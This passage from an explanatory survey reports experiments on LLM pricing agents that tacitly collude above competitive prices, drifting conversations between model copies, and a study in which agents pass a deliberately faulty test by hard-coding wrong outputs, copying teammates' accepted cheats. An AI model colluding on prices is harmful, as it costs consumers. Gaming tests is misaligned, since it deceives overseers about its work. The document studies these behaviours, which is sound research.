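- The undercutting prompt encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that charging less than its competitor usually means selling more.

Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices (above the Nash price), but the profit prompt led to much higher ones. Agents with either prompt already knew that lower prices sell more, and said so in all 20 trials when asked, so the difference wasn't due to useful information in the undercutting prompt.

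The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds, with profits multiplied by 100. On that scale the Nash profit is 22.29 and the joint-monopoly profit is 33.75.

| Agents | Price | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | Sometimes above 1.92 | Close to 33.75 | Close to 1 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.689 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt that favours early profits | 1.685 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
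| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |

The third row tests the theory's prediction that impatient sellers should find it harder to collude. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices barely changed, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. However, the instruction didn't specify how strongly to prefer early profit, so an agent could follow it and still be far more patient than the threshold of 0.39 requires.

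The August 2026 version of the paper also repeats the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was about 70% of the way from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price, but the average profit was only 43% of the way from the Nash profit to the joint-monopoly profit. If both sellers had steadily charged the average price of 1.79, each would have earned 32.5, well above the actual 27.19. Prices must therefore have varied a lot between sellers, rounds or games, which isn't what we would expect from a stable cartel.

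Fish and colleagues also paired an agent given the profit prompt with one given the undercutting prompt. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but both agents still charged more than the Nash price. The agent with the undercutting prompt earned more than the other.

### Do the agents fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues looked for signs of punishment in the prices themselves. Using rounds 101 to 300, they estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round:

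new price = constant + s × own last price + r × rival's last price

Here, s measures how slowly an agent changes its price, and r measures how closely it follows its rival. With the profit prompt, s was 0.48 and r was 0.10. With the undercutting prompt, s was 0.28 and r was 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from zero. So after a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent less than it otherwise would have, and this effect roughly halved each round.

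That pattern is consistent with punishment, but the punishment would be too weak to deter the undercut in the worked example. Suppose seller 1 cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662 for one round and then restores it. According to the estimates for the profit prompt, seller 2's price falls by 0.027 in the next round, and its reductions over all rounds after the undercut add up to about 0.05. Near the joint-monopoly price, each reduction of 0.01 in seller 2's price costs seller 1 about 0.005 a round. The punishment therefore costs seller 1 about 0.026 in total, roughly a third of the 0.074 it gained by undercutting. The agents might respond more strongly to a cut that large, since the estimates average over all the price changes that occurred.

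A seller may also follow a price cut without meaning to punish anyone. If seller 2 cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662, a seller that cares only about its profit in the current round should cut its own price from 1.66 to 1.55 to keep its customers. Its price falls by 0.41 for each unit of seller 2's cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives a range of 0.29 to 0.44 for this ratio, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. Prices that move together are therefore weak evidence of punishment.

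Fish and colleagues tested whether worries about price wars affect prices by replaying rounds from recorded games. For each replay, they reset the game to an earlier point, replaced the plans in one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased the insights and ran the round again. They did this with three different sentences for each agent in all 42 games and for each of rounds 2 to 13, making 3,024 replays.

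The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. This is a little over 4% of the joint-monopoly markup of 0.925 (Fish and colleagues round this to 5%) and 9% of the distance from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both sets of replays erased the insights, so the difference between them must come from the sentences.

The worry about price wars raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 under the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents on the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. If so, they rarely wrote about it, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one.

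The replays show that an agent's written concerns can change its next price. But they cover only the early rounds, and they don't show what the other seller would do, including whether it would ever start the price war the agent writes about.

### Collusion or poor optimisation?

Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce and no human designed. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses the term for high prices in general. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington's stricter definition, under which sellers collude only if a scheme of rewards and punishments keeps their prices up. The distinction matters for competition law, which mostly targets agreements. It also affects the choice of remedy, because a seller whose prices are high because it misreads its market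 may need only a better pricing program.

Agents can reach high prices without punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which algorithms with no memory, which couldn't punish anyone, restricted output even more than algorithms with memory did. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) proves that some learning algorithms can settle on high prices without rewards or punishments, simply because of how they learn alongside each other.

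Some language models also make obvious pricing mistakes. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, which shouldn't affect a seller that understands its market. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had charged far more than the joint-monopoly price, but after the change it charged almost exactly that price. It seems to have favored certain numbers regardless of their value in the market. An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, priced so high that it earned only 13% of the Nash profit.

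GPT-4 is harder to dismiss as a poor optimiser, because as the only seller in a market it earned 99% of the maximum profit in nearly every round after the first 100. Fish and colleagues chose it for this reason, after four other models had failed to find the best price. However, the best price in that test was fixed, whereas a seller with a competitor has to adjust to a new best price whenever the competitor's price changes.

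High prices do not always begin with a high opening price. *Position: Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 started within 5 cents of the Nash price and still showed what the paper calls tacit collusion. A high starting price therefore cannot explain the result, but other kinds of error might.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that had charged about the joint-monopoly price charged less when they were given less information. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the detailed price history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. These effects are rough estimates because results varied widely between the five runs of each version. Prices stayed well above the Nash level even when the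 agents couldn't see each other's prices. Punishing observed price cuts can't explain the increase that remained, although an agent might guess from its own falling sales that its rival had cut its price.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

A more direct way to look for punishment is to make one seller cut its price and see what its rival does. Tran and Yu copied a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that determine their next answers. In one copy they forced a seller to cut its price for one round, and they left the other copy alone. Because the copies are otherwise the same, the difference between them shows the effect of the cut. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to drop to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 in the next round has fully matched the cut.

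Of nine agents that Tran and Yu tested without extra training, only GPT-5.2 responded to a rival's forced price cut strongly enough for them to call it punishment. With Fish and colleagues' instructions, it lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut, far more than a seller would to protect its current profit. But the evidence that this sustained a cartel is weak. The forced cut didn't clearly lose money for the rival, and only two of the eight games looked like a cartel. Across all eight, the average price was above the joint-monopoly price, while profits were only 27% of the way from the Nash profit to the joint-monopoly profit. If both sellers are charging more than a monopoly would, matching a price cut isn't much of a punishment, since both can earn more at the lower price.

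Tran and Yu also trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B to set prices. Copies that trained against a tit-for-tat seller learned to keep their prices high but never responded to a cut. Copies that trained against a seller that kept undercutting them learned to match cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable. When Tran and Yu paired each kind of agent with a copy of itself, both pairs had a profit index of 0.96. Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished the two pairs, but a seller that undercut its partner would have gained in the pair that ignored cuts and lost in the pair that matched them.

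Even the original evidence of punishment is now in dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers and then turned off learning. They confirmed that a one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. But the rival usually cut its price after a forced price increase too, which is odd if its price cuts are meant to discourage undercutting. The best plan of price changes, calculated against each partner's fixed strategy, would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because neither seller tried such a plan.

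The high prices also depended on each seller facing the partner it had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers that had trained with different partners, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The sellers had not learned a general strategy for colluding that they could use with a new partner.

Tran and Yu nevertheless count Q-learning sellers as punishers, because their rivals' response makes a one-round cut unprofitable. The two papers largely agree about what the sellers do, and disagree about how much a punishment has to deter. Convincing evidence that a pair of language models is colluding in the strict sense would have to show that:

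- the sellers respond to a forced price cut by more than they would to protect their current profit
- the cut costs the seller that made it more in later rounds than it gained
- longer or more gradual plans of undercutting lose money too
- agents that care only about the current round don't respond in the same way

Longer plans are the hardest to test with language models. A Q-learning seller's strategy fits in a table of 225 situations, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best plan against it exactly. Because a language model can respond to any history and any set of notes, an experimenter could instead train another agent to exploit the model in copies of the market. If that agent found a profitable way to undercut, the threat of punishment wouldn't explain why high prices were stable. Failure to find one would make the case for collusion much stronger, though a better-trained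 agent might still succeed.

### Other markets

High prices also appear when demand follows a different formula. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), Veras Neves and Brandão Bussmann tested a market with linear demand, in which the Nash price is 6 and the joint-monopoly price is 8. Their agents settled above the competitive price without communicating. Bichler and colleagues found high prices even when the products were identical and the cheaper seller won every customer. Competition in such a market should push prices down almost to cost, leaving consumers with nearly all the benefit of trade. When two agents with full price histories competed, consumers kept only 15% of that benefit.

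Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents sold several products in Cournot markets, where sellers choose how much to supply and the total supply determines the price. The agents came to dominate separate products without being told to collude and, as *Institutional AI* (2026) notes, without communicating directly. As with high prices, this division doesn't prove that the agents were threatening each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* shows that simpler learning algorithms can divide advertising keywords among themselves without any punishment.

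Buyers can hold prices down in a similar way. Fish and colleagues had two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's value and leave no profit. The agents kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when their prompt emphasised that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it emphasised that higher bids win more often.

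In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) had language models play both roles in a simulated metals market. Sellers that could message each other were more likely to collude. Regulatory oversight made collusion less likely, but mixing different models among the sellers didn't always reduce it.

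## Does pairing different models make collusion less likely?

Most pricing experiments pair two copies of the same model, but real competitors may buy their pricing software from different companies. Two different models may fail to keep prices high. Sellers that don't communicate have to arrive at similar prices independently and guess how a rival will respond to a price cut, which is easier if the rival works the same way. But two different models may also settle into different roles, with one holding a high price and the other following just below it. A mixed pair could then charge as much as two copies of one model, or more.

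### Patience, information and size

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, introduced one difference between the sellers at a time in the standard two-seller market. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. A line in the prompt set each agent's discount factor to 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted). Each pairing played ten games. A game ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

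| Pair | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 1.51 to 1.58 | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one large and one small | 1.78 | 21% |

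Keppo and colleagues chose to vary patience and information because both affect whether punishment can deter a price cut. They assume the same punishment as in the earlier calculation, a permanent return to the Nash price, but a cut may go undetected. Let D be what a seller earns in the round when it undercuts, C what it earns by colluding and N what it earns at the Nash price. If its rival detects a cut with probability ρ, a seller prefers to collude when its discount factor satisfies

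δ ≥ (D − C)/[D − C + ρ(C − N)]

In the standard market, the threshold is still 0.39 if the rival detects every cut, 0.56 if it detects half of them and 0.87 if it detects one in ten. Both sellers have to meet the threshold. A short-sighted seller never does, so the theory predicts that a patient seller can't collude with a short-sighted one.

The patient and short-sighted agents' prices were still 10% above the Nash price, perhaps because the patient agent was leading. A patient seller whose rival always charges whatever earns the most in the current round does best by charging about 1.64, because the rival then charges about 1.55. The patient seller earns 0.24 and its rival 0.30, compared with 0.22 each at the Nash price. In the game that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 on average and the short-sighted one 1.60, and prices like these don't require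 any threat of punishment.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that a difference in patience itself disrupts collusion, but lower overall patience explains almost all of the fall in price when one of two patient sellers is replaced by a short-sighted one. A mixed pair of sellers, like the mixed pairs in simulated crises, has to be compared with both kinds of matched pair. The midpoint between the price charged by two patient agents and the price charged by two short-sighted ones is 1.64, and the mixed pair charged 1.62.

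The theory also doesn't easily explain the effect of unequal information. At a discount factor of 0.95, a rival would have to detect only 3.4% of price cuts to deter them. An agent that can't see its rival's price can still see its own sales, which would fall from 36.5% to 21.7% of customers after the undercut in the earlier example. In practice, the agent with less information kept its price near 1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried to go higher, and the rival settled at 1.55. Keppo and colleagues didn't test two agents that both lacked this information, so their results don't show whether prices fell because the information was unequal or because some of it was missing.

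In a smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five games per pairing, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, while a patient and a short-sighted agent charged 2.00. Both averages are above the joint-monopoly price of 1.925, but the patient pair's is high enough to cut profits substantially. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn 0.24 in the patient pair and 0.33 in the mixed pair, close to the joint-monopoly profit of 0.34. Judged by profit, mixing made these sellers more successful at colluding, although the lower price alone would suggest that differences weaken collusion.

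Model size made little difference to the final price. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter one charged almost as much as two large agents, though they took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for the large pair. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger agent as the leader because, in one game, it changed its price less often and the smaller agent gradually moved towards its price. The larger agent then undercut the smaller one, dropping to 1.75 while the smaller one stayed near 1.80. At those prices, the larger agent earns about 0.34 and the smaller one 0.30.

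The Q-learning programs first trained against each other, then each played a language model agent. The two never settled on a stable price, whether or not the program kept learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning programs can't interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learning sellers also lost most of their high prices when they met Q-learning sellers they hadn't trained with. So an unfamiliar partner may be enough to break up collusion, even if it uses the same algorithm.

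Bichler and colleagues found that language model agents could do well against other kinds of pricing programs. Against simple programs that undercut their rival, the agents quickly learned to set a high price for the programs to follow, which kept both prices from falling to cost. Against standard learning algorithms, which try many prices at random in the early rounds, the agents earned high profits.

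### Four providers in one market

Fish and colleagues report that prices stay high when two sellers use different pricing agents. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this more widely with cheap models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each ran with as little reasoning as its provider allowed. The market had four sellers, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a joint-monopoly price of 2.05. Lee tested 11 compositions: four with four copies of a single model, six with two copies each of two models, and one with one copy of each model. Lee ran 20 games of 200 rounds for each composition.

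Collusion is harder with four sellers than with two. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two patient copies of one model charged a price about 73% of the way from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price, while four copies charged a price about 42% of the way.

The table shows the average collusion index over the last 50 rounds of Lee's games. An index of 0 corresponds to the Nash profit and 1 to the joint-monopoly profit. When a model was paired with itself, it played all four seats.

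| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **Claude** | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| **DeepSeek** | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | | | | −0.15 |

GPT's score was negative because its agents charged too much, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, well above the joint-monopoly price, and in 14 of the 20 games their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. If all four sellers charge 3, about 93% of customers buy nothing and each seller earns 0.034, less than half of the Nash profit. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Gemini made a similar mistake in four games, when all its agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

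Mixing models had no consistent effect. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and DeepSeek together scored 0.73, well above 0.48, the midpoint of their scores in separate markets. Claude and DeepSeek together scored 0.33, below their midpoint of 0.52. The clearest effect was in the market with all four models, which scored 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for the four models separately. None of the effects in markets with two models remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

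Lee attributes the pattern to where prices start and when they stop moving. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every game and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Gemini's prices started higher and were still higher when they stopped falling, so a market with two Gemini agents tended to settle at a higher price. Forcing Gemini to open at 2.50 would test this explanation, since both its own prices and its partners' should then settle lower.

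GPT agents also affected their rivals. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 games without a GPT agent but in only 11 of the 100 games with one. The GPT agents kept making small moves towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals responded.

### The price of leading

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that made money by colluding. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and had a collusion index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude when paired with it, and Claude earned slightly more than Gemini. GPT earned less than every model it was paired with. With all four models in one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini earned less than both.

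This fits an old economic theory of price leadership. A leader that keeps its price high loses customers to its followers, who also benefit from the high price. The patient seller in the earlier calculation likewise earns 0.24, while its short-sighted follower earns 0.30. Leading is still worthwhile if the alternative is the Nash price.

Gemini's disadvantage lasted because it rarely responded to being undercut. After round 30, when a rival's price newly fell at least a cent below its own, Gemini cut its price in the next round only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek. This makes it unlikely that the threat of punishment was keeping these prices up. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at the joint-monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices may have stayed high because no agent tried a cut that large, although a large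 cut might also have drawn a stronger response.

### A written ban and outside enforcement

*Institutional AI* compared same-provider and cross-provider pairs in a Cournot market with two products, where the two firms can avoid competing by each taking over one product. Each pair played 15 games under each of three conditions: no rule, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and outside enforcement. The experimenters scored every game from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the Nash outcome.

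| Pair | No rule | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Without a rule, cross-provider pairs scored 3.22 on average and same-provider pairs 2.98, so using different providers didn't prevent collusion. The market may have made coordination unusually easy, though. The firms had different costs, so each could concentrate on the product it made more cheaply, whatever model its rival used. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) also reports tacit collusion in a larger market, among five language model agents whose firms differed in size and production costs.

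The written ban barely changed the average score, from 3.10 to 3.02. Outside enforcement lowered it to 1.82 and reduced the share of severe cases from 50% to 5.6%. A program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. It imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions over 90 games.

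An expected penalty deters collusion if it is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding:

pS ≥ C − N

A penalty deters collusion if pS exceeds the extra profit from colluding, where p is the chance of a penalty in each round and S is its size. In the standard pricing market, that extra profit is 0.1146 a round, or 34% of what a colluding seller earns. A fine of 35% of those earnings would therefore have to be almost certain to deter collusion, while a 75% fine would need to be imposed in only about 45% of rounds.

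The scores probably overstate the benefit of enforcement, because the program penalised the same specialisation and dominance that determined the score. Agents could lower their scores without competing much harder. Total profit fell by 16%, partly because of the fines. The agents also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it, which they didn't get under the written ban. Sending the notices without fines would show how much the penalties mattered.

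Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that an instruction had a dramatic effect in their GPT-5-mini experiment.

| | Two-product market | Pricing market |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent chooses | How much of two products to supply | The price of one product |
| Agents | Three same-provider and three cross-provider pairs | Two patient GPT-5-mini agents |
| Instruction | A written ban on collusion and dividing the market | An instruction to avoid collusion, without saying how |
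| Games per condition | 90 | 5 |
| Result | Average score changed from 3.10 to 3.02 | Average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04 |

Differences between models can't explain all of this, because both experiments used GPT-5 Mini. In the two-product market, two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. The different measures don't explain it either, since total profit in that market fell by only 4% under the ban.

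More likely, the instruction is easier to follow when an agent sets a single price, because it can just charge less. In the two-product market, each firm would have to supply more of the product that costs it more to make, which can seem unprofitable even to a firm that isn't colluding. The instruction was also worded differently in the two markets, and using the same wording in both would show whether that mattered.

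However, the instruction in the pricing market didn't produce normal competition. At a price of 1.04, barely above the cost of 1, each seller earns about a tenth of the Nash profit. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged about the same without any instruction against collusion, so this model may be prone to extreme price cuts whenever it isn't aiming for long-run profit.

The best way to intervene may also depend on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of oversight in a pricing duopoly: recording the agents' decisions, asking an agent once to revise its price, and vetoing prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive benchmark, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the benchmark under all three.

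### When rivals share one adviser

If two sellers ask the same model for pricing advice, their prices can rise together even if neither seller reacts to the other. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse this with a simple mathematical model. The adviser is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which both sellers share. Each seller's advice matches the mode with probability ρ (in this theory, ρ has nothing to do with detecting price cuts), and both sellers follow the advice they get. Their profits are:

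| | Rival charges a high price | Rival charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges a high price** | 2r | r |
| **Seller charges a low price** | 2 + r | 2 |

The number r, between 1 and 2, measures how profitable high prices are. If r = 1.5, a seller earns 0.5 more by charging a low price, whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the provider periodically retrains the adviser on both sellers' results, which makes it more likely to recommend high prices if sellers that charged them earned more on average.

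High prices can look better in this data because a seller that receives high-price advice usually has a rival that received it too. Suppose the two modes are equally likely, and let A be the chance that both sellers receive the same advice:

A = ρ² + (1 − ρ)²

A seller advised to charge a high price earns r + Ar on average, and one advised to charge a low price earns 2 + r − Ar. High prices look better when A is greater than 1/r, which happens when ρ is above

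ρ* = [1 + √((2 − r)/r)]/2

With r = 1.5, the threshold for ρ is 0.789. If ρ is 0.85, the sellers receive the same advice 74.5% of the time, and high prices earn an average of 2.62, compared with 2.38 for low prices. Retraining then makes high-price advice more common, even though either seller would earn more by ignoring it.

Below the threshold, retraining always leads the adviser towards low prices. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, and which one the adviser reaches depends on where it starts. With ρ at 0.85 and a lot of data before each retraining, an adviser that starts in high-price mode more than 15.4% of the time settles at 84.6%. One that starts below 15.4% ends up recommending low prices.

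Frequent retraining on little data makes the outcome less predictable. Cao and Hu simulated advisers that started in each mode half the time. Prices ended high in 15% of the simulations with retraining after every round, and in all of those with retraining after every 64 rounds.

Businesses may raise ρ without meaning to, because they often reduce the randomness of a model's answers to get consistent prices. But a model's advice can be very consistent even at its default level of randomness, as in Lee's experiment, where every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00.

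The theory doesn't explain why language model agents reach high prices within a single experiment, since nobody retrains them between rounds. It also assumes that the adviser has no information about past prices, whereas the agents in pricing experiments are given a long price history.

In a revised version of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), Cao and Hu conclude that using different providers pushes the market towards competition. In their theory, advice from an unrelated model gives a seller no information about what its rival will charge, so low prices always look better. But Gemini and Claude earned more in a shared market than either did in a market where every seller used the same model. Agents that can see each other's prices can follow a leader even if they use different providers.

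## What happens when two agents talk or work together with no conflict between them?

Agents can lead each other astray even when they have nothing to compete for. Two copies of one model, left to talk freely, may drift into subjects that nobody raised, and an agent in a team may copy a teammate's cheating. But a model might also drift or cheat alone, so the other agent isn't necessarily the cause.

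### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes how the model behaved in tests. In one test, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them only a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

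Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Kyle Fish recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same path, though their flavour and exact endings varied.

The experimenters partly determined how long the conversations lasted. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

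Opus 4 also reached this state when it wasn't talking to a copy of itself. In automated audits, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, it started by planning a hidden criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases. Talking to a copy probably makes the drift more likely, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the audits gave the model a specific task or role.

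### Newer models and mixed pairs

For the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The blissful ending, which Anthropic identified by its all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those with models from the 4.5 generation onwards.

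Conversations between the newer models still drifted, but they ended differently. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. Some pairs invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found the spiritual state in other companies' models. They ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached it in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

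Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the generation in which Anthropic says the bliss ending disappeared. The two results may differ because they rely on different definitions of bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort the conversations into six phases and counted the last two, meditative convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss. They could therefore count a quiet exchange of symbols as bliss, while Anthropic could class it as an emoji exchange. The opening prompts also differed.

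The drift doesn't seem to make models more dangerous. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models harmful requests after these conversations, and the models that had room to improve refused or deflected more of them. The spiritual content may have contributed little to this improvement, since a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, pairing models with copies of themselves (self-play) and with different models (cross-play). They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies lie close together, and compared where conversations ended. In self-play, each model had its own typical ending. In cross-play, the two partners' endings were 23.6% closer together on average than the same two models' endings in self-play.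 The results ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly farther apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

Some models seemed to influence their partners more than others did. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual ending and Claude Haiku only 27%, but this measure exaggerates influence. Any single self-play conversation has quirks that neither the partner's conversation nor the next one will share, and losing those quirks looks like a move towards the partner. A model whose conversations vary a lot will therefore seem easily influenced. The 23.6% figure doesn't have this problem, and the style of the replies also points to real influence. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did, and its partners began to do the same.

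### How a slight lean can grow

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the drift to a small bias that compounds from turn to turn. If each reply is slightly warmer or more spiritual than the message before it, the conversation can end up far from where it began.

A simple formula shows when this happens. Suppose x measures how spiritual a message is, b is how spiritual the model would be in reply to a neutral message, and k is the share of its partner's tone that it carries over. Then

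next x = b + k × last x

If the partner always sends neutral messages, every reply scores b. If two copies talk to each other and b = 1, the messages score 1, then 1 + k, then 1 + k + k², and so on. When k is below 1, the scores level off at 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1.1, the twentieth message scores 57, and the scores keep growing until something else stops them. This is the same structure as Richardson's model of an arms race, with tone in place of weapons. A modest change in k has a large effect on the outcome, which might be why the outcomes differ so much between successive versions of Claude.

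The formula omits the fact that an agent also reads its own earlier messages, which matters for the solo baseline. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card reports that when a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi", the model usually invented a story and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Its replies then shrank to a single emoji or "hi". The user contributed nothing new, so the model must have been building on its own messages. Astral Codex Ten's analogy, in which an AI image becomes a caricature after repeated copying, also requires only one model.

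Not all leanings grow stronger in conversation. When Ko and Geiping let two copies of a model discuss a controversial topic without assigning them sides, each model settled at its own level of support and stayed there rather than moving to an extreme position.

### One teammate's accepted cheat

Giving agents a task reduces the drift but doesn't stop it. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026), 12 pairs of models worked on a game based on the Fibonacci numbers. All the pairs often strayed to variations of the task, and a few strayed much further. Two copies of the same model didn't necessarily echo each other when they had distinct roles.

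Working together can also spread misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test. The test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

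Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and wrote down each design and its predictions beforehand. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted code that cheated and rejected honest code.

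Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did.

The teammate caused only part of that difference. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A lone agent that read the same sentence cheated 44% of the time, so it is fairer to compare the 94% with this figure than with 7%.

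| What a GPT-5.6 Luna agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record, without the acceptance sentence | 6% |
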